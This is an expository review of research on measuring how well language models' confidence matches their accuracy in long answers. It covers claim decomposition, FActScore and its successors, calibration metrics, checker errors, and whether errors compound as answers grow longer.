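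The most complete check covers every such rule at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock movements and treated the answers as betting odds. If the odds conflict, a bettor can combine bets to profit whatever happens, which is called a Dutch book. In one case a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise, and 82% to one or the other. Buying the first two bets and selling the third guarantees a profit. The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the smallest adjustment that would make all the probabilities consistent, where the size of an adjustment is the change in the probability that moves most.

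That adjustment averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. Adding questions about what both stocks would do together increased the adjustment by about 0.24 points. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of questions, more closely related questions still produced less consistent answers. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make consistency ten times worse.

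An inconsistency of a fraction of a point is much smaller than the 45-point range that ten calibrated claims leave open. The result comes from one model working from lists of past stock returns, which are much tidier than facts about a botanist. But it suggests that, for a good model, staying within the limits is easier than judging where between them an answer lies. Consistency alone can't determine where the answer lies, because all three patterns of error in the ten-claim table obey every rule of probability.

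## How is confidence measured claim by claim?

The calculations so far began with a list of claims and a probability for each. Models write paragraphs, so researchers have to turn the text into a list of claims before they can measure confidence. They usually follow four steps, illustrated here with a two-sentence biography of the botanist: "She was born in Bristol in 1841 and trained at Kew. In 1869 she married a surgeon, and she later collected ferns in Madeira."

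First, a language model splits the text into separate claims, which is called decomposition. Next, the researchers give each claim a confidence, which here is the share of ten further biographies, written by the same model, that support the claim. Then a person or a program checks each claim against evidence such as Wikipedia.

| Claim | Samples in support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bristol | 9 of 10 | True |
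| She was born in 1841 | 9 of 10 | True |
| She collected ferns in Madeira | 9 of 10 | True |
| She trained at Kew | 6 of 10 | True |
| She married in 1869 | 6 of 10 | False |
| She married a surgeon | 3 of 10 | False |

The last step is to apply the usual measures to the claims. All three claims at 90% are true, one of the two at 60% is true, and the one at 30% is false. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, and weighting them by the number of claims at each level gives an ECE of 0.13. The Brier score is 0.11 and the AUROC is 0.94. Six claims are too few for a stable result, so researchers pool the claims from hundreds of answers.

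*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) used an early version of this procedure with a different source of confidence. It traced each claim back to the words that expressed it and took the geometric mean of their token probabilities as its confidence. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.69. Unlike a product, it doesn't shrink just because the wording is longer. Within a family of models, larger ones were better calibrated on short phrases but not necessarily on paragraphs. The paper also introduced LitCab, a small trainable layer that adjusts token probabilities. For Llama 2 7B, LitCab cut ECE from 0.171 to 0.101 on short search-engine questions, but only from 0.169 to 0.166 on biographies.

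### FActScore and its successors

The splitting and checking steps come from *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). It splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and measures accuracy rather than confidence, as the share of those facts that a chosen source supports. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

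Human annotators split biographies of 183 people into individual facts and checked each one, for about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a model to check each fact against them. Its best variants came within two points of the scores from human annotators.

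The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Later tools relax some of these assumptions. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims with Google searches, so it can cover many more topics. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) handles text that mixes checkable and uncheckable statements. D-FActScore (Chiang and Lee, 2024) handles names that several people share. Without it, a biography that mixed facts about two people with the same name could pass, because each claim is true of one of them. OpenFActScore (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the original assumptions. All of these tools keep the two basic steps.

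### From accuracy to calibration

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, gave the formal definition of calibration over claims. A model is calibrated at the atomic level if, for every β between 0 and 1,

P(claim is true | confidence in the claim = β) = β

The corresponding definition for whole answers compares an answer's confidence with the share of its claims that are true. This is a weaker test when an answer's confidence is the average of its claims' confidences, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a biography makes two claims, a true one with 20% confidence and a false one with 80%. Its average confidence is 50% and half of its claims are true, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though both individual confidences are badly misleading.

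Zhang and colleagues tested seven open models on three sets of questions and found that models with good calibration for whole answers often had poor calibration for individual claims. Some of this difference comes from averaging the claims in each answer before scoring, which tends to lower the Brier score because the square of the average gap between confidence and correctness can't exceed the average of the squared gaps.

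They compared two kinds of confidence estimate. Generative estimates come from sampling consistency, as in the botanist table. Discriminative estimates come from showing the model a claim and either reading P(True) or asking for a rating from 0 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies and on WildHallu, a set of subjects that people had asked chatbots about:

| Confidence estimate | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, WildHallu | AUROC, WildHallu |
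|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.100 | 0.83 | 0.111 | 0.82 |
| Rating | 0.268 | 0.71 | 0.053 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.87 |
| Average adjusted for disagreement | 0.041 | 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.88 |

Combining the two kinds of estimate helped, but combining two of the same kind did not improve calibration. Estimates of the same kind were more strongly correlated, so a second one added less information.

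The adjustment in the last row shifts weight between the two estimates according to how far apart they are. The algebra reduces to a simple rule:

combined confidence = weighted average − γ × (difference between the estimates)²

where γ is a small constant, such as 0.1. If sampling gives 90% and the rating gives 30%, the adjustment takes off 3.6 points. It can never raise confidence, so it should help most when the plain average is too high.

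Anyone using sampling must also decide how to count samples that don't mention a claim. If a further biography leaves out the botanist's marriage, it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that she married in 1869. Zhang and colleagues' better version counted such samples as not supporting the claim. When they ignored these samples and compared only supporting with conflicting ones, Llama 3 8B's ECE on biographies rose from 0.10 to 0.37. A model may mention an invented detail in only one sample, in which case no other sample contradicts it.

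### Splitting, scoring and aggregation

The most systematic comparison of these methods is *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, February 2026). It divides the process into splitting an answer, scoring its parts and aggregating the scores. The comparison used 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, each wrote one main answer and ten further samples per request.

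The researchers compared splitting answers into sentences with splitting them into claims. The same biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash were 72% correct by claim and 46% correct by sentence, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence count as incorrect. Claims were also easier to rank by correctness. The best AUROC for each model's biographies was 0.73 to 0.80 for claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for sentences. The comparison slightly favors claims, because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept all sentences.

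For scoring, the simplest method estimates how strongly each further sample entails a claim, meaning that the claim follows from the sample, and averages the results. Graph methods link every claim from every sample to the samples that entail it, then score the claim by its position in the network. Another method turns the claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. The ranges below cover the five models on biographies:

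| Scoring method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Graph: closeness to other nodes | 0.73–0.80 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Graph: PageRank | 0.69–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Consistent answers to a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.17–0.29 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.09–0.23 |

Entailment does about as well as the best graph method with less computation, and using more than five samples helped little. PageRank puts claims in a useful order, but its scores are poorly calibrated. They sum to 1 over the whole network, so each is too small to make sense as a probability. The question method has trouble when a question has several right answers, as described earlier. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor, but "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can also be answered with "comedian" or "writer". On the science and geography questions, even the best method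 for each model had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.72.

A plain average of the claim scores was the best overall predictor of the share of true claims. Using the minimum score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17. This comparison favors the average because the share of true claims is itself an average.

Adjusting scores afterwards can fix their calibration but often not their ranking. The standard methods, temperature and Platt scaling, stretch or shift all the scores by one formula, which normally keeps them in the same order. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they applied scaling to claim scores in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, their method had a better ECE than an ordinary score based on token probabilities (0.006 against 0.090) but a worse AUROC (0.62 against 0.77).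 On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its ECE was 0.41 because GPT-4o confidently asserted them. Both datasets mostly call for short answers, so these results are weaker evidence about biographies.

### What counts as one claim?

All of these figures depend on how finely someone splits the text into claims. Suppose a biography makes four claims, each with 80% confidence, and one is false. Only 75% are true, so the model is overconfident. Now suppose someone else splits the same biography more finely, dividing "She was born in Bristol in 1841" into a place and a year, and "She collected ferns in Madeira and the Azores" into two destinations. There are now five true claims instead of three, and still only one false claim. If every claim keeps its 80% confidence, 83% are true and the model is underconfident.

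One reply is to give the smaller claims new confidence figures. If a place and a year have an 80% chance of both being correct, and they are independent and equally likely to be correct, each has about an 89% chance. Using these figures for the four new claims makes average confidence 86%, and the model is overconfident again, by three points instead of five. Rescoring helps, but the size of the error still depends on the splitter.

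Coarse claims can also produce errors in the other direction. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the checker repeatedly accepted claims with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the effect of finer splitting depends on the checker. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), both projects trained splitters to suit a particular checker, and *Distill and Align* improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. This is sensible for catching errors, but for calibration it means that changing the checker may also change the number of claims.

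Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. "She married in 1869" is impossible to check without knowing who "she" is, and a bare surname may lead the checker to the wrong person. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should make sense by itself while adding as little information as possible. These aims conflict, because added details may be wrong. "The botanist born in Bristol in 1841 married in 1869" identifies the woman, but a wrong birth year would make a correct marriage claim look false. Current splitters usually manage this well. When Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims, 13 needed more context, one misstated the answer, and three claims had been left out.

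Some claims depend on others however they are worded. If the botanist never married, there is no good answer to whether her husband was a surgeon. Min and colleagues' annotators labeled such claims irrelevant, along with claims that had nothing to do with the person. FActScore includes irrelevant claims in the total, which lowers the model's score. Perplexity AI often copied unrelated search results, and based on their published figures, its score would rise from 71% to about 85% if irrelevant claims were left out.

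### Which claims should count most?

FActScore weights every claim equally, so a botanist's birthplace counts as much as her main discovery. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each claim's correctness by its relevance to the question. It averages the results within each answer, averages the confidences in the same way, and compares the two averages across many answers, grouped by confidence.

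Weighting correctness by relevance gives less credit for true but pointless statements, but it changes what confidence means. Suppose a biography makes three true claims at 90% confidence each, with relevance scores of 1, 1 and 0.1. The relevance-weighted correctness is 0.70, so the model appears overconfident by 20 points even though every claim is true. To be calibrated, its confidence would have to reflect something like the chance that a claim is both true and useful. Scoring each claim as true or false and weighting its calibration error by relevance would avoid this problem. Yuan and colleagues' measure also averages confidence and correctness across an answer before comparing them, so overconfidence in one claim can cancel underconfidence in another, even though the measure is called "fact-level".

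Their method gives every answer the same weight, whereas pooling the claims gives long answers more. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every claim in two biographies, one with 10 claims, of which 8 are true, and one with 40, of which 20 are true. Pooling the claims gives 56% accuracy and a gap of 24 points. Averaging the two biographies' accuracies gives 65% and a gap of 15 points. The pooled figure is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is true, while the average is the chance if a biography is picked at random first and then a claim from it. Lengths vary this much in practice. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and the largest Alpaca model wrote 17.

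Pooling also makes a sample look larger than it is. Bouchard and colleagues had 7,972 checkable claims from Llama 4's biographies, but these came from at most 500 answers, and claims about one person are often wrong together. Margins of error should come from resampling whole biographies instead of single claims.

### When the checker is wrong

Automatic checkers can be accurate on average and still unreliable on individual claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single facts in biographies better than a checker built on the smaller LLaMA model. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly to accept unsupported facts, so it estimated that 65% of the facts were supported, where humans found 58%. The LLaMA checker's mistakes went both ways and largely canceled out, giving an estimate of 59%.

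A checker's errors can cancel out in an accuracy score but still distort calibration, which compares verdicts with the confidence given to each claim. Suppose a checker gets 10% of claims wrong at random. When a calibrated model gives claims 95% confidence, the checker will mark only 86% of them as true on average (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so the model looks overconfident by nine points. At 50% confidence, the errors don't change the average share marked true. Random errors also pull AUROC toward 0.5.

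An error rate of this size is plausible. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's checks, using samples in which Gemini had judged half the items correct and half incorrect. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, such as the wrong verdicts on short biographies that Meyer and colleagues overturned by hand. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) also reports signs that superficial features of wording influence automatic checks of summaries.

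"Not supported" doesn't always mean false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity AI. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, and seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true. Annotators had mislabeled three, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. The rest were subjective or irrelevant. When a page is short, as an obscure botanist's might be, a claim's absence from it is even weaker evidence that the claim is false.

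### True claims in a misleading answer

An answer can pass a perfect claim-by-claim check and still mislead by leaving something out. One biography in *FActScore* covers Mary I of England's exclusion from the line of succession but not how she was restored to it and became queen. Its claims are accurate, but a large part of the story is missing. FActScore doesn't penalize such omissions, and a model can raise its score by writing less. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate along with the score.

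The order of true claims can mislead as well. "She left the society. Her rival accused her of theft" suggests a different story when the two sentences are reversed. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of texts that mislead in this way. A model rewrote summaries of television episodes and books so that the separate claims remained correct but the overall narrative was false. Calibration over the separate claims can't detect this error, because every claim deserves its high confidence.

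Padding an answer with obvious truths can similarly lower its measured calibration error. If a biography has ten claims with an average calibration gap of 0.20, adding ten obvious truths at nearly 100% confidence cuts its expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.10, even though the reader learns nothing more and the original claims are no better calibrated.

### Ranking within one answer

Someone reading a biography wants to know which of its claims to check, but the usual AUROC mostly measures something else. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows this with an example about repeated answers to two questions, adapted here to claims in two biographies. The biography of a famous person has nine true claims out of ten, and every claim has a confidence of 100%. The biography of an obscure person has one true claim out of ten, and every claim has a confidence of 0%. Over all 20 claims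 the AUROC is 0.90, which looks excellent, but within each biography it is 0.50 because every claim has the same score.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula, for repeated attempts at problems:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

For biographies, λ is the share of true-false claim pairs that come from the same biography. In the example, λ is 0.18. With 500 biographies of equal length, λ is at most 1/500, so at least 99.8% of the comparisons are between claims about different people. A method can therefore get a high pooled AUROC largely by recognizing which people are obscure. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling groups of different difficulty can reverse the ranking of two methods.

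This makes the AUROC of up to 0.80 in the 2026 comparison hard to interpret for a single biography. The entailment scores vary from claim to claim, but their averages also correlated with the accuracy of whole biographies, at 0.56 to 0.73 depending on the model. Part of the high AUROC therefore probably comes from differences between well-known and obscure subjects. Those differences help a reader decide which biographies to distrust, but are less useful for deciding whether to doubt the claim about the marriage or the one about the expedition.

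The remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each biography and average the results. Biographies whose claims are all true or all false have to be left out, which will exclude more and more answers as models improve. Reporting this average alongside the AUROC for all claims pooled together would show whether a method can rank claims both within a biography and across biographies.

### Fixed facts and exact answers

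Several of these problems shrink when researchers compare confidence methods on the same answers, with one splitter and one checker. Every method is then scored on the same claims and the same mistaken verdicts, so differences between methods are more reliable than any single ECE. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a second splitter to see whether the conclusion depends on how answers are split into claims, and check a sample by hand to see how far to trust the verdicts.

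A stronger remedy is to fix in advance a list of facts that each answer should cover, as the UNCLE benchmark does. Every model is then tested on the same facts, omissions become visible, and padding doesn't raise the score. However, this method misses errors outside the list, including the invented details that make long answers risky. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) instead uses tasks where the correct value of each unit is known beforehand. This removes the need for a fallible checker, but such tasks are much less like a request for a biography.

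## Do errors and false confidence grow as an answer gets longer?

According to a well-known argument, language models are bound to fail at long answers. If each step of an answer has a chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the product rule gives a chance of (1 − e)^n that all n steps are correct. When e is 1%, a 100-step answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made this argument since 2022, treating each token as a step. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that he still held this view in September 2025.

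Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how long an answer can be before its chance of being fully right drops to one half. The limit is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% per token and 700 for 0.1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that, by the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step, such as from 99% to 99.9%, lets a model complete much longer tasks.

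Miranda identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the risk is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Recovery can change the result completely. Suppose a model working on a problem has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 9% chance per step of getting back. However long it works, its chance of being on track never falls below 90%. Miranda proposes testing a mathematical model of this kind against real systems but reports no results. Recovery matters less in a biography, where a wrong birth year remains wrong unless the text later corrects it.

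The formula describes the answer as a whole. If e is constant, the hundredth claim is as likely to be true as the first, and the expected share of true claims is the same at any length. Only measurement can show whether later claims are in fact less accurate than earlier ones.

### Unequal risks and sudden failures

Some tokens carry much more risk than others. In "She married a surgeon", the model could easily get "surgeon" wrong, but hardly "a". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge of the world, and the rest:

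chance that all are right ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

They argue that the error rate of tokens other than the k key tokens approaches zero as context builds up, so reliability depends mainly on k. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are safe, it is entirely right about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens carried the 1% risk, it would be entirely right about 0.004% of the time.

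How reliability declines then depends on how k grows. If k eventually stops growing, so does the risk, and if k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability declines much more slowly than exponentially. But a constant share of 9% makes k grow in proportion to length, so reliability still declines exponentially, only at a slower rate. For k to grow more slowly than length, later text has to add fewer new facts. An essay that elaborates one thesis may do this, but a biography keeps adding names and dates. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a synthesis and that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together.

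Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, shows that the argument doesn't require errors to be independent. Suppose that while an answer is still acceptable, each step has at least some fixed chance of introducing an error that later text cannot undo. The chance of an acceptable answer then falls at least exponentially with length. The proof depends on that fixed minimum risk, which Arbuzov and colleagues deny for most tokens.

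Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code, where most tokens depend on their neighbors, than in poetry, where rhyme and mood connect distant lines. A checker that catches errors soon after they occur would slow the decline, and is easier to build for code. This contrast between code and poetry is plausible but not fully proved, since Majumdar's bounds allow an exponential decline for both.

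Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in repetitive tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, they gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three tasks that each repeat one simple operation: shifting each letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Most tests used 100 problems at each length, and the models had no calculators or other tools.

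A constant, independent risk failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems and then collapsed, reaching 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 steps. Hou and colleagues describe this with a risk that grows with length:

chance that all N steps are right = exp(−β × N × α^(N − 1))

β is the initial error rate, and α is the factor by which it grows. If α is 1, the decline is exponential, but the fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The table below uses illustrative values of 0.001 for β and 1.03 for α, and compares the result with a constant error rate that also gives a 50% chance of error at 76 steps.

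| Steps | Constant risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 97% |
| 40 | 69% | 88% |
| 80 | 48% | 44% |
| 120 | 33% | 2% |

A model whose risk of error grows during a task is more reliable on short tasks than the exponential formula predicts, and much less reliable on long ones. Three other formulas fit the data about as well, so the sharp fall in reliability is well established but its exact shape is not. It is also unclear whether the fall happens because early errors cause later ones, since independent errors would produce the same curve if each step were harder in a longer problem.

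Whatever the cause, splitting each problem into pieces helped. On the quantum symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point rose from about 80 steps to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it failed to combine correct pieces in 18% to 24% of cases.

### Errors that lead to further errors

The idea that early errors cause later ones is older than today's chatbots. In training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token can leave the model continuing text unlike what it was trained on, which makes another error more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri et al., 2022) adapts a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. If the model's average error per step is ε on human text, its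 total error over T steps of its own text should lie between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, in the worst case.

In one experiment, a small version of GPT-2 continued Wikipedia passages, and researchers compared its predictions with those of another copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The total difference grew almost as fast as the square of the text's length, but it measured departures from the second model's predictions, not false statements. Other researchers at the time doubted that exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output, did much harm.

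Later work on false statements called a model's tendency to build on its own mistakes "hallucination snowballing." Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that this research used short questions and found that models could identify the errors they had carried forward.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect by editing the record of a model's earlier answers. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers judged each addition relative to the previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the seven open models in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

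The more wrong totals the researchers put in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length also had an effect. Larger models were no less sensitive to past errors, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by them. The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family reliably kept a simple count that rose by one each turn.

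A model's initial confidence may not protect it from the effects of earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without mistakes earlier in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two was 0.30 after two mistakes and about zero after ten. After ten mistakes, the model was no more likely to solve the problems it had consistently solved without them than to solve the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation after two mistakes was higher, at 0.52.

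### Long answers with exact solutions

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, by Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, presents SALT, a benchmark of tasks with known answers for tracking accuracy and confidence through a long answer. Exact labels matter for measuring ranking, because if 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect AUROC of 1.0 would fall to 0.9.

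| Task | Problems | Units | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | 300 | 28,972 | The partner of one DNA letter |
| Kronecker product | 300 | 8,618 | One number in a matrix |
| First-order logic | 400 | 8,410 | The truth value of one variable |
| Words collection | 300 | 6,000 | One word of a given kind from a passage |
| Code | 148 | 1,934 | One element of a program's output |
| Matrix multiplication | 300 | 863 | One number in a matrix |

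Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on these 54,797 units. They averaged the results over the six tasks so that DNA wouldn't dominate. The DNA task only requires swapping A with T and C with G, yet average accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 68.0% for code. The main results exclude two other tasks, mazes and abstract grid puzzles, which covered fewer models.

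Models were more accurate early in their answers than late. When an answer had no errors so far, the next unit was usually right, but when 15% of the units so far were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. Both reasoning models and ordinary models showed this pattern, which was weaker for code and stronger for Kronecker products.

Some of this decline may come from the scoring. A unit counts as right only if it matches the unit at the same position in the correct answer, so one missing DNA letter can cause most of the letters after it to be marked wrong. When the researchers used an alignment method that allows for gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict scoring because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error.

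The association between past and future errors also doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones. Suppose half of the DNA strings are easy, with each letter right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each letter right 40% of the time. Even if errors within each string are independent, an answer with many errors so far almost certainly belongs to a hard string, so its next letter has only about a 40% chance of being right.

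To test whether earlier errors cause later ones or are only associated with them, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers on the DNA task. They chose a position in an answer, changed some earlier letters from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, and had the model write the letter at that position again. They then compared this letter with the one the model wrote after its original text. Since the model, the string and the position were the same, differences in difficulty could not explain a change in accuracy. The DNA task suited this experiment because a letter's correct partner never depends on earlier output, so the edits did not change the right answer.

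In 51,260 comparisons, including the unedited answers, past errors affected later accuracy. Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance that the next letter was right by 21 points on average, while repairing letters raised it by 8 points. These figures account for separate changes in the last ten letters. Changing the share of correct letters across the whole answer had about twice the effect of an equal change in the last ten letters alone, so old errors continued to matter. However, the edits were random, and natural errors may do more or less damage.

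After the researchers controlled for earlier errors, the chance of a correct letter still dropped by 43 percentage points as answers grew, and 95% of that drop had occurred by about 67 letters. They call the effect bounded because it levels off, but it does so at low accuracy. For answers with no errors so far, their fitted curves put accuracy at 92% near the start and at most 23% at the longest lengths. They did not assign lengths at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the edits provide.

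The reasoning models in this study seem less robust than those in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but the two findings may be compatible. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors and let the model think again at each turn. The SALT comparison of reasoning models shows only an association between early and late errors within single answers, and difficult problems can produce both.

### Confidence along the answer

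On SALT, calibration got worse toward the end of answers. When Amit and colleagues used the average token probability of each unit as its confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of answers to above 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, but calibration could have held if confidence had fallen with it, so token probabilities probably stayed too high.

Adjusting the scores afterwards removed much of this error. The most effective method sorts confidence scores into bins on one part of the data, then replaces each score with the share of units in its bin that were correct. If units with a raw score near 90% were right 40% of the time, their new confidence is 40%. This kept ECE low through most of an answer, but not at the start. AUROC got worse, however, because giving every unit in a bin the same confidence discards the differences between them. A method that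 keeps the scores in their original order avoids this but leaves more calibration error.

Confidence ranked units within a single answer poorly, with AUROC mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. Ranking was clearly better for whole lines, at least when the researchers pooled lines from different answers. Confidence might therefore help someone find a suspicious row in a matrix without showing which number in the row is wrong.

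Verbal confidence did worse than scores based on token probabilities, for both calibration and ranking. The researchers asked for verbal confidence in all the units at once, after the answer was complete, so this doesn't show how well a model would do if it stated its confidence while writing. They also didn't test sampling consistency. The combined probability of all the tokens in a unit was the best score for ranking. For calibration, the highest single token probability in the unit was slightly better than several other scores.

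Reasoning made answers more accurate but their errors harder to find. Compared with matching models without reasoning, accuracy rose by 78.2% and ECE improved by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58. Median AUROC losses elsewhere in the study were smaller, at about 2% for asking an ordinary model to think step by step, 5% for models trained to reason, and 12% for both together. Higher accuracy accounted for all of the improvement in calibration, with no sign that reasoning made models better at judging their own answers. AUROC may have fallen because reasoning removes the errors that were easiest to spot.

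### From DNA strings to biographies

A model that translates DNA has to keep its place in the input. If its output so far contains random wrong letters, it may no longer be able to tell which letter comes next. A model keeping a running total also has to use its latest output at every step. But in a biography, where the botanist collected ferns doesn't usually depend on the year she was born, and the model can recall one fact even if it got the other wrong.

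In SALT's own comparisons with other tests, models that did well on SALT also tended to do well on established tests of knowledge and science, but the ranking of confidence methods carried over less reliably. Methods that worked best on whole lines in SALT also tended to work best on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the ranking agreed only weakly with the one on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Biographies depend heavily on knowledge, so the best confidence method for matrices may not be the best for them.

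Zhao and colleagues give more direct evidence about prose. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. Their checker agreed with human judgments on 89% of a sample of claims. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

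This decline is gentle, but the averages understate how much accuracy drops in the later text. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and claims are evenly spread, the other 400 words must be about 89.5% accurate.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues first changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across everything after the opening rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. In unaltered biographies, the claim right after an unsupported one was slightly more likely to be unsupported too, with a correlation of about 0.1, but later claims were not. Length alone also had little effect. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether the section before it had 100 words or 400.

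The main cause seems to be that the model runs out of facts it knows well. In biographies, accuracy was 86.0% when the model wrote 400 words about either early life or career, and 88.3% when it wrote 200 words about each. Both totaled 400 words, but writing more about one topic required more obscure details. For example, a 200-word biography of an Indian judge gave the wrong year for a promotion, while the 100-word version left the year out.

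These results come from one old model, and a wrong birth date is a mild test of how errors spread. If the opening sentence confused the botanist with another woman of the same name, the rest might well describe the wrong person. The correlation between neighboring claims would not reveal such a case either, because Zhao and colleagues calculated it relative to each biography's own error rate. Still, their experiment is much closer to an ordinary long answer than DNA is, and it gives little support to the idea that one small error makes everything after it wrong. They did not measure confidence, so it is unclear whether the rise in miscalibration that SALT found also occurs in biographies.

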